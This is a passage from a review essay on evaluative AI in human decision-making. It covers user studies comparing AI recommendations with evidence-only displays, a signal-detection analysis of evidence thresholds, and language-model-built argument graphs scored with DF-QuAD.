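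One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction, so they didn't know which price range the evidence referred to. The hypothesis-driven group saw no prediction but could look up the evidence for and against all three ranges. The Brier score in the table measures the gap between the likelihoods people gave and the correct answers, so lower is better.

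| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups, though the differences were small. Hiding the prediction seems to explain the drop in overreliance, because overreliance was almost the same whether people saw evidence for one price range or for all three. However, showing evidence for all three made people much less likely to miss a correct answer than showing unlabelled evidence did.

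These results depend on how often the model was wrong. Compared with the group that saw predictions, the hypothesis-driven group matched the model's wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often, but matched its right answers about 7 points less often too. The benefit outweighs the loss when the model is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a more accurate model, the loss would be larger once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true break-even point is probably lower, since someone who avoids the model's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one.

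In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained their answers. Those who could see evidence for every price range mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two ranges had similar support. But the group was vulnerable to what Le and colleagues call deceptive evidence. For one house, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The system made no recommendation, but its evidence favored one answer so clearly that it had much the same effect.

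One possible remedy is contestability, which lets people challenge a particular argument, weight or piece of evidence and see the result change. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a skin cancer prototype in which doctors can correct the features the AI has detected, and the AI then revises its suggested diagnoses. This would help a doctor who noticed that a feature was wrong, but it would not have helped with the house, where the features may have been accurate yet misleading.

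An independent experiment found no benefit from evaluative AI. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each stranger, including age, education and part-time work. The evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence that the person earned more than the median and another for evidence against it. Their average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of five groups. People who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173, and people with no help scored 0.200. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

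The experiment is some evidence against a reliable benefit from evaluative AI, but it doesn't show harm, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and each person made only four estimates. Kornowicz also gave people more facts to consider than the other study did and hid the evidence until they asked for it, which could explain the conflicting results. Miller has since studied the question again with Benk in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares five designs on a different task.

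### Putting the evidence into words

Le and colleagues showed their evidence as bar charts, which can be hard to read. In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues built EADS, a system that people can question in ordinary language. In an imagined conversation about how to classify a job advertisement, the system offers "data engineer", "data scientist" and "software engineer" as possibilities. When the user asks about "data scientist", it replies that the advertisement contains the word "data" but not words such as "Python".

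EADS works out what counts for or against each option without using its language model. A conventional classifier first scores every option. Three separate programs, called explainers, then estimate how much each feature pushed the classifier towards or away from each option, on a scale from −1 to 1. EADS labels a feature as a pro if its score is above 0.1, a con if below −0.1, and neutral if in between. It also calculates how far the three explainers agree. The language model receives all these results in its instructions and puts them into words when the user asks.

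This arrangement gives the language model less room to invent arguments than if it wrote them from scratch. Ermellino and colleagues tried 50 inputs with several models and found no invented or inconsistent content. But the wording of the answers can still mislead people. When two explainers call a feature a con and the third calls it neutral, EADS reports a "consensus" of about 77%. If one called it a pro, another a con and the third neutral, the same formula would still give 61%, which most people would take to mean that the explainers broadly agreed.

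Ermellino and colleagues tested EADS with 50 people, who read the same online post and ten ready-made exchanges with the system about it. They then chose one of four topics for the post, and 88% chose the correct one, atheism, while the other 12% chose Christianity. When asked whether the system could help people make informed decisions, 68% gave one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale.

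These results show that a language model can present this kind of evidence in a form most people find acceptable. Ermellino and colleagues saw them as evidence that EADS helps people classify correctly and catch a classifier's mistakes. The study can't support that conclusion, because nobody classified the post without EADS, and people may have recognised its topic just by reading it. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, have since proposed a more formal basis for such systems, in which software computes how arguments affect one another.

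### Will people make the effort?

Miller anticipates several objections to evaluative AI, including that it takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. Miller concedes that it probably won't reduce mental effort and that people may like it less, as happened with cognitive forcing. But Miller replies that it can still save effort compared with having no support, for example by showing only the likely options and putting the most important evidence first.

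The extra effort was small in the experiments. In the house-price study, people with evidence for every price range took no longer than people with a recommendation, and did not find the task significantly harder. In Kornowicz's study, people with evidence for every option took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and reported a similar mental load. But these were simple tasks with two or three possible answers. Ermellino and colleagues warn that their system's output could become overwhelming as the number of options and features grows.

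People may also avoid the effort by ignoring the evidence, just as they ignored explanations. Miller calls this "a very real risk", but expects people to engage more with evaluative AI because it gives them control and follows a process they would naturally use. The experiments offer little support for this so far. Only 57 of the 91 people in Kornowicz's evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers, compared with 3.1 among people with no AI. Kornowicz suggests they may have been leaving some of the thinking to the AI. In the house-price study, people who explored the evidence for themselves did not feel significantly more in control than people who were given a recommendation.

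Miller could reply that these participants were members of the public with little at stake, an objection Miller had already raised about earlier experiments in which people ignored explanations. The objection is fair, because experts who must answer for a decision have more reason to read the evidence, but it applies equally to the favourable results of Le and colleagues.

### Will people look only for evidence that they are right?

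People who choose which options to explore can choose badly. A doctor already convinced that a lesion is harmless might look up that diagnosis, read the evidence for it and stop. Evaluative AI offers some protection by showing the evidence against that diagnosis on the same screen. But it does not make the doctor open the page for melanoma, which might contain the strongest reason to reconsider.

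Miller argues that starting with a favourite option is not a problem in itself, and cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that software should help people test their first idea, as Prudence does. However, those trainees looked for contrary evidence themselves, and showing it to someone who is not looking for it may have less effect.

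In Kornowicz's experiment, people who opened the evidence usually clicked both buttons within a few seconds of each other, so they showed little sign of seeking only one side. But they had no strong opinions about the incomes of four strangers, so this was an easier test than one with experienced doctors who had already formed a firm first impression.

### What if the model alone would do better?

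When a model is more accurate than the person using it, withholding its answer may lead to worse decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI system's probabilities. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

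The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it was given only the X-ray. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, but on average became no more accurate, because their estimates got better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

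Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model much like the weight-of-evidence sum, in which a radiologist starts with the log odds from their own reading and adds a weight for the AI's prediction. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, which on its own would only have made the AI less helpful. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. This double counting, described earlier, can make a person's judgment worse than it would have been without help.

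The researchers then calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. For one common finding, if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The best policy rarely gives a case to a radiologist with AI help, because the AI alone does better when it is confident and an unaided radiologist does better when it is not. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, the best policy would give them many more cases with AI help.

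The experiment did not test evaluative AI, since the radiologists saw only probabilities. Evidence might have helped them avoid double counting in particular. If the AI had shown that its estimate depended on a shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist could have given the estimate less weight. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not hold for other kinds of AI help, such as generative AI. But their results set a demanding standard for evaluative AI, which has to do better than both a person working alone and a system that divides the cases between people and the AI.

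Miller responds by limiting evaluative AI to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore the options. For decisions made at scale, Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve them. Reading X-rays at under three minutes per patient does not fit the description of evaluative AI's intended use well. A harder case is a rare and serious decision on which the model is more accurate than the person accountable for it. Withholding the model's answer may preserve a doctor's judgment but harm the patient. If the model decided instead, no doctor would have weighed the evidence and be able to justify the choice.

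## Argument graphs that compute how strong each option's case is

The house-price experiment added up the weights of evidence, which is valid only if the findings are independent. In a 2026 position paper, Yin and colleagues, including Miller, suggest instead using an argument graph, a network whose nodes are arguments and whose links show which arguments support or attack others. Software uses the network to calculate the strength of each option's case, then ranks the options.

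CONSULT, the system for stroke patients, also linked arguments that attacked each other, but it either accepted an argument or didn't. In the graphs that Yin and colleagues describe, every argument has a strength between 0 and 1.

### Calculating an option's strength

For the pregnant woman choosing between a second caesarean and a vaginal birth, a graph for the caesarean has one node for the option itself and one for each argument about it. Every node has a starting weight. An argument's weight reflects how strongly someone believes it, while the option usually starts at 0.5, which favours neither side. Links can also have weights, which reflect how relevant an argument is to the one it points to.

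Suppose there are two arguments for the caesarean. The notes of her first operation suggest a vertical scar (0.6), and she wants to avoid a long labour (0.5). The argument against is that she would take longer to recover from surgery (0.4). These numbers are invented, and all the links have full weight.

Most of the systems described below combine such numbers with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It works as follows:

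1. Combine the supporters: 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.
2. Combine the attackers in the same way. There is only one, so the result is 0.4.
3. Subtract the attack from the support: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.
4. Move the option that fraction of the way from its starting weight to 1: 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.7.

If the attackers had been stronger than the supporters, the option's score would have moved towards 0 instead. The final 0.7 measures only how the supporters compare with the attackers, given the starting weights, and does not mean there is a 70% chance that a caesarean is the right choice.

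Suppose the doctor finds that the scar is horizontal and removes that argument. The remaining supporter has a strength of 0.5, so the difference in step 3 falls to 0.1 and the option's strength falls to 0.55.

The same rule applies at every level of the graph. If the scar argument stays and the doctor adds an argument that the woman will have help at home (0.5), it attacks the argument about recovery, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The caesarean then rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although the new argument is not directly about caesareans.

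DF-QuAD's result depends on how the author divides up the arguments, a weakness it shares with the argument counting in Fox's medical systems. Listing the vertical scar twice in different words would raise the caesarean's strength from 0.7 to 0.76. DF-QuAD also doesn't let a single argument veto an option. If a fact that rules out surgery attacked the caesarean with the maximum strength of 1, the caesarean would still end at 0.4, because its supporting arguments would offset most of the attack. Fox and colleagues avoided the veto problem by letting an excluding argument override the weaker kinds.

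### An example with three treatments

Yin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a three-layer graph. The bottom layer contains symptoms and test results, such as a high fever, a cough and a positive PCR test. The middle layer contains possible diagnoses, including viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and asthma. The top layer contains three treatments: antivirals, antibiotics and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways. Each diagnosis is both a hypothesis that the symptoms support or attack and evidence for or against the treatments.

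Every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has full weight. With O-QuAD, a relative of DF-QuAD, antivirals and antibiotics both end at 0.40 and the bronchodilator at 0.31, so antivirals and antibiotics rank joint first. A doctor who saw only the ranking would not know that all three treatments ended below 0.5 because the arguments against each one outweighed the arguments for it.

The equal weights are unrealistic, since a positive laboratory test is usually stronger evidence than a cough. Yin and colleagues say that the example is a simplification with no clinical validity, and in practice someone would have to choose better weights. But it isn't clear what the weights should measure. The paper variously suggests an argument's importance, confidence that it is valid, and the severity of a symptom. A mild cough that the doctor has heard would get a high weight for confidence but a low one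 for severity.

### What a ranking should guarantee

Yin and colleagues propose seven principles that a ranking of options should satisfy. The last column gives their view of whether O-QuAD and several similar rules satisfy them.

| Principle | What it requires | Do existing rules satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | New or stronger evidence for an option never lowers its rank | yes |
| Balance | Changes that keep the evidence for and against equal do not alter the ranking | yes |
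| Equivalence | Options with the same evidence for and against rank equally | yes |
| Dominance | If the evidence against two options is equivalent, the one with more or stronger support ranks at least as high | yes |
| Robustness | Small changes in the evidence do not cause large changes in the ranking | unclear |
| Explainability | People can see why one option ranks above another | probably, with existing methods of explanation |
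| Contestability | People can challenge the evidence, the weights and the ranking | promising |

The "yes" for monotonicity needs qualifying. Yin and colleagues rely on proofs in an earlier paper, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), that stronger support never lowers an option's strength in a graph without loops. But an option can become stronger and still fall in the ranking if the same evidence helps a rival more. In the following example, calculated with DF-QuAD, a cough supports two diagnoses that both start at 0.5.

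| | Other arguments | Strength if the cough is 0.5 | Strength if the cough is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis A | supporter of 0.8, attacker of 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Diagnosis B | none | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Giving the cough more weight strengthens both diagnoses, but A drops from first place to second. This breaks the principle as Yin and colleagues state it, and symptoms often point to several diseases. A doctor might still find the new ranking reasonable, since the cough is B's only support.

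*Social Argumentation Systems* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, 2025), a study of online debates, offers a more precise way to describe robustness. It defines a property called smoothness, which limits how much an argument's score can change when the graph changes. Bikakis and colleagues note that the right limit depends on the use. Scores that barely change with one user's input may suit a product review site, while a small forum may need each contribution to have a visible effect. But even smooth scores can produce a fragile ranking. Antivirals and antibiotics tied at 0.40, so a tiny change to one weight could put either first.

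The principles concern how a ranking responds to evidence, so a ranking based on false evidence could still satisfy all of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a correctly built graph, and that building one reliably is the main bottleneck.

### Graphs written by language models

Building an argument graph by hand takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have begun to use language models for it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for deciding whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and can then write arguments for and against each of those. In a separate step, the model scores how convincing each argument is. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system calls the claim true if the result is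 above 0.5.

One example uses the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70, and the claim's final strength was 0.75. These arguments would have raised a starting score of 0.5 to only 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.7. Most of its final strength therefore came from the model's initial estimate.

The same pattern appears in the accuracy results. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives results for two OpenAI models, with one argument for and one against each claim. "Step by step" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

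| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Step by step | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model chooses the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exam questions | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical exam questions | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning. This is fair when the model chooses the claim's starting weight, but accuracy is 7 to 9 percentage points lower when the weight starts at 0.5 and only the arguments can change it. A good part of the system's accuracy therefore comes from a starting weight that the graph does not explain.

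Those models are now old, but a recent test with newer ones was even less favourable to the original method. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) gave several systems 2,186 true-or-false questions about the outcomes of debates, including US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 74.4% right when it answered directly, but with Freedman and colleagues' method it got 65.7% with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two.

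Han and colleagues then designed a version for debates. The language model writes arguments from each real speaker's viewpoint and scores each argument's validity and relevance separately. The starting weight comes from a decision model, which gives probabilities for fixed answers and does not write text. This version got 78.4% of questions right, compared with 77.0% for the decision model alone, a gain of about 31 questions. With a starting weight of 0.5 instead, it got 74.8% right, barely better than the language model's direct answers and worse than the decision model's.

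The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, adding the graph corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33 new ones. This suggests argument graphs are more useful for checking doubtful cases than for checking every answer.

Han and colleagues also tested how well the systems could fact-check claims using passages found on the web. ArgRAG, an earlier system that builds a graph from such passages and calculates an answer from it, was less accurate in all six comparisons than a language model that simply read the passages. Han and colleagues' own method uses a graph to work out which passages survive attacks from more credible ones, then passes everything to a language model, which gives the answer. When they used this method only for cases where the graph rejected at least one passage, it beat the plain language model in all six comparisons,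 by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. However, the graph no longer determines the answer, so it can't fully explain it.

### Correcting the graph

Accuracy is one reason to use argument graphs, and another is that people can change an argument and see the effect. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) aim for this in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, which proposes that a language model write the arguments and a separate program evaluate them. If the case for a drug is strong because it treats the patient's condition, a doctor could add that another condition makes the drug unsafe for this patient. The program would recalculate every strength that depends on the new argument, and the result might then be against the drug.

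Freedman and colleagues proved that DF-QuAD responds to such changes in the right direction. Strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side can never weaken the claim, and doing the same on the other side can never strengthen it. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as on the claim's side. The proof does not guarantee that a correction will change the answer, or even the claim's strength. For example, once a supporter has a strength of 1, adding another makes no difference.

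In most of these systems, a correction affects only one case. Dejl, Williams and Toni designed ArgEval to carry corrections over to later cases (*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, 2026). They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four clinical guidelines and built a general graph for each of nine treatments, with conditions for when each argument applies. For each patient, ArgEval removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates a score for each treatment.

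The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, using rules reviewed by a cancer specialist to decide which treatments were suitable. The best version's scores matched the rules 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the same language model scoring treatments directly. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and the worst version matched only 44% of the time. ArgEval did badly when the language model chose the treatments' starting weights, the opposite of what happened with claims. Dejl and colleagues think this is because ArgEval sets these weights before using any information about the patient, so a treatment that is good in general may start with too high a weight for someone it doesn't suit.

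To test corrections, the researchers took a version that matched 80% of the time and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the weights of arguments about a high dose of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions that the system used to decide whether surgery was possible. These changes fixed that patient's ranking and raised the match rate across all patients to 88%.

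The result is promising, but the researchers knew which treatments were right, and a doctor with a difficult patient may not know this. A mistaken correction would spread to other patients as easily as a correct one. Yin and colleagues also warn that people may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident, and suggest restricting who can contribute or giving less weight to less trusted sources.

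*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* presents an algorithm that starts with the strength someone wants an argument to have and adjusts the weights of the links until the argument reaches that strength. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, because the weights represent the viewer's tastes. In medicine, the algorithm could help a patient express how much she cares about recovery time. But a doctor could also use it to find weights that justify a decision already made, and the resulting graph would look no different from one built in good faith.

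### A faithful explanation can still be false

Supporters of argument graphs often describe the graphs' explanations as faithful, meaning that they show the actual calculation behind the result. This is an advantage over the reasons a language model gives for its own answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it. But a faithful explanation can still rest on false premises. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system labelled a true claim false because the language model had given a score of 0.9 to a fallacious attacking argument. Lowering the score to 0.5 produced the correct answer.

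The explanation also leaves out how the arguments got their weights. The graph shows that the fallacious argument counted for 0.9, but not why the language model gave it such a high weight. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a similar graph to record decisions about data, points out that an assessor has to supply these weights before the calculation can start. Stable results from the calculation do not show that the decision is sound.

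In Freedman and colleagues' system, the same language model writes and scores the arguments, so it may overrate its own mistakes. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests having a separate decision model do the scoring. The one relevant comparison gives this idea little support. When Han and colleagues had a decision model provide all the scores, accuracy on the debates fell from 78.4% to 76.5%.

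Evidence traces are a more direct way to check premises. Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to link to the passage it came from, so that people can spot claims a language model has invented.

### When a ranking acts as a recommendation

Yin and colleagues describe a ranking as the system's "preferences", which the person is free to reject, rather than a decision. They also argue that ranking suits evaluative AI because it covers several options without forcing a single recommendation. But a person who sees one treatment at the top of a list, with the highest score beside it, has in effect received a recommendation. Miller was more cautious and imagined a tool for skin lesions that highlighted diagnoses without ranking them.

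People tend to favour items near the top of a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that found this in search results. Choosing a web page matters much less than choosing a treatment, so doctors may be more careful. But in the CAPSULE experiment, doctors seem to have benefited from the ranking of the drugs and not from the reasons.

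A designer could keep the graph and hide the ranking, for example by listing the treatments alphabetically and showing the arguments without the final strengths. People could still challenge individual arguments, but they would lose the calculation's main output and have to weigh the arguments themselves, as Miller intended.

Choosing between these designs requires experiments with people, but the tests described here measured only the software's answers. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether checking the arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people can find the mistakes, and whether the final decisions are better.

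*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a working system for such experiments, a website where people can enter a claim, adjust the weight of each argument with a slider, add their own arguments and upload documents for the language model to use. The designers limited the graphs to two levels to avoid overwhelming people, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a single claim can still come with 72 arguments. A busy person may well skip them and look only at the final score.

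## An experiment comparing advice with evidence alone

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller separated the influence of a recommendation from that of evidence by giving some people a recommendation, others evidence, and others both. They measured accuracy and how much evidence people needed before saying yes.

Benk and Miller begin with two imaginary forensic analysts, Laura and Sergio, who search thousands of digital files for suspects. Laura's software suggests a match, highlights the evidence for it and shows a high confidence score. Sergio's software makes no recommendation but lets him explore ambiguities and other ways to read the data. Both analysts correctly identify the same suspect. Benk and Miller suspected that the two kinds of software would still lead people to apply different standards of evidence, and therefore to make different mistakes over many cases.

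The experiment tested this with word puzzles that posed the same kind of yes-or-no question. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. If they thought it was, they also picked out the words that belonged to it. The puzzles contained deliberate red herrings. In such a puzzle, Mars, Galaxy and Milky Way might suggest astronomy but turn out to be chocolate bars. Accepting a false theme is like accusing an innocent person, and rejecting a real theme is like missing a guilty person.

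The AI's help came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had generated in advance and fixed at 70% accuracy. They recruited 320 people in Britain through a website and kept 290 after exclusions. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without, in one of five randomly assigned groups:

- **No AI:** people worked alone.
- **Recommendation:** the AI said whether the theme was present.
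- **Recommendation with explanation:** the AI also gave reasons and indicated its uncertainty.
- **Recommendation with exploration:** people could also explore other interpretations of the words.
- **Evidence only:** people explored the evidence and the uncertainty without a recommendation. This was the hypothesis-driven design that Miller had proposed.

### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

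Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell real themes from false ones and on how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores at least 10 on a checklist. Some children with the disorder score below 10, and some without it score 10 or more. If the psychologist lowers the cut-off to 8, they will catch more children who have the disorder but also mislabel more who don't. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they need a better checklist.

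In most tasks the score is only a feeling, such as how guilty a defendant seems, so researchers must infer a person's cut-off from their answers. They use the hit rate H, the share of real cases where the person says yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false cases where the person says yes. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

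sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell real cases from false ones, and higher values mean they can tell them apart better. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs to say yes. At 0 they favour neither answer, below 0 they accept weaker evidence for a yes, and above 0 they demand stronger evidence. The table applies the formulas to invented results for Sergio and Laura.

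| | Sergio | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, and its z | 80% (0.84) | 89% (1.23) |
| False-alarm rate, and its z | 20% (−0.84) | 33% (−0.44) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.39 |

Suppose each analyst reviews 100 guilty people and 100 innocent ones. Sergio gets 80% of the 200 cases right and Laura gets 78%, so they look similar on accuracy alone. But Sergio misses 20 guilty people and accuses 20 innocent ones, while Laura misses 11 and accuses 33. She is about as good as Sergio at telling the two groups apart, but she needs less evidence to call someone a match.

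Seemingly minor features of a task can move the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Benk and Miller wanted to know whether an AI's recommendation has a similar effect.

### What the recommendations changed

The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that saw a recommendation had a significantly lower evidence threshold than people without AI.

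| Group | Change in c compared with no AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | yes |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | yes |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | yes |
| Evidence only | −0.09 | no |

The threshold fell most when the AI explained its recommendation, which counts against the idea that explanations help people judge a recommendation critically. People who saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations had about as low a threshold as people who saw only the recommendation. The recommendation itself therefore seems to have mattered more than any lack of contrary evidence.

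Benk and Miller also compared the ten puzzles with feedback to the ten without. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the two halves, while people in the evidence-only and no-AI groups did not. Every group got better at telling real themes from false ones, and the evidence-only group improved most. Benk and Miller think a recommendation discourages the effort people need to improve at the task. That is plausible, but the difference in improvement is only suggestive because the groups' overall sensitivity did not differ significantly.

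### How different was the evidence-only group?

Evidence alone may lower the threshold, as recommendations appear to, even though the change in the evidence-only group wasn't statistically significant. Each figure in the table has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.06. The usual margin of about two standard errors puts the change in that group between −0.21 and +0.03, so it could have been zero or as large as the change from a plain recommendation.

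The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) warns about a related mistake in his blog post *the difference*. He imagines one experiment that finds an effect of 25 and another that finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant and the second isn't, yet the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Researchers have to compare two groups directly to find out whether they differ, and Benk and Miller do not report such a comparison between the evidence-only group and the others.

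Their figures allow a rough comparison. Every change was measured against the same no-AI group, so if the groups were similar in size and spread, the difference between any two changes also has a standard error of about 0.06. The plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.10 more than evidence alone did, which is about 1.7 standard errors and falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For the recommendation with exploration, the difference is 0.12, which is right on the borderline. For the recommendation with explanation, it is 0.25, or about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people accept weaker evidence when an AI recommends and explains than when it only provides evidence, but it gives less support for the same effect from a plain recommendation.

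The individual measurements were also coarse. If half of the ten puzzles in each phase contained a real theme, a single answer would change someone's hit rate by 20 percentage points. A person who never accepted a false theme would have a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to substitute a slightly higher rate. Averaging over nearly 60 people per group removes much of the noise, but the values of c still depend partly on the rate they choose.

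### Was the lower threshold a worse one?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". However, people without AI demanded a lot of evidence before they accepted a theme. Their baseline threshold was 1.16 in the statistical model, and the recommendations moved people closer to the neutral threshold of 0, where neither answer has an advantage.

A person with Laura's sensitivity of 1.67 and a criterion of 1.16 would detect only 37% of real themes and accept 2% of false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, as in the group with explanations, would raise these figures to 51% and 5%. If half the themes were real, the share of correct answers would rise from 67% to 73%. These figures show only that a lower criterion can improve accuracy, because the sensitivity comes from the invented example and the experiment found no significant gain in accuracy.

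The best threshold depends on how common real cases are and how much each mistake costs. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for it, which can be written as:

best c = ln (odds against a real case × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d′

If real and false themes are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is 0 and so is the best criterion. At a sensitivity of 1.67, a criterion of 1.16 would be ideal only if a false alarm were about seven times as bad as a miss. For the group with explanations, the ratio would be about four. Seven may well be too low when a false alarm means accusing an innocent person of a crime, but in a word puzzle there is no obvious reason for a false alarm to be worse than a miss. Staying close to the unaided threshold is therefore good only if that threshold was a good one, which the experiment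 could not show.

People may also have only appeared to lower their standard of evidence. Someone who copied the AI's answer in one puzzle out of ten, and judged the other nine as before, would seem to have a lower threshold too. If this person started with a criterion of 1.16 and a sensitivity of 1.67, and the AI was right about 70% of real themes and 70% of false ones, their criterion would fall by about 0.22, close to the drop Benk and Miller measured for the plain recommendation. Their sensitivity would also fall, to about 1.40. The experiment found no significant difference in sensitivity, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but there were too few puzzles per person to rule it out. Comparing people's answers when the AI said yes with their answers when it said no would help to separate occasional copying from a general change in standards.

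### The cost in time

People in the evidence-only group took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation, and they were not significantly more accurate. At those rates, an analyst with 1,000 files would need about 13.5 hours with evidence alone and 8 with only a recommendation.

Most of the extra time may come from reading the evidence rather than from lacking a recommendation. In Kornowicz's experiment on estimating strangers' incomes, people who saw the evidence straight away took about 56 seconds per estimate without a recommendation and 57 with one. People who saw no evidence took about 41 seconds, with or without a recommendation. A system that recommends an option but also gives people evidence they are expected to read would probably lose much of the time advantage.

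### Would experts respond the same way?

Benk and Miller report that experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted people's sensitivity but not their threshold. But their participants were members of the public, and the experts were those who knew more about this sort of task. A forensic analyst is trained in how much evidence a match requires and may have to defend that judgment in court. The stakes were also lower than in the decisions Miller had in mind.

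An experiment with clinicians was less favourable to evidence alone, though it measured accuracy and not thresholds. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 clinicians decide under time pressure whether injured children in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. When a display organised the patient's information and recommended what to do, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. With the information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

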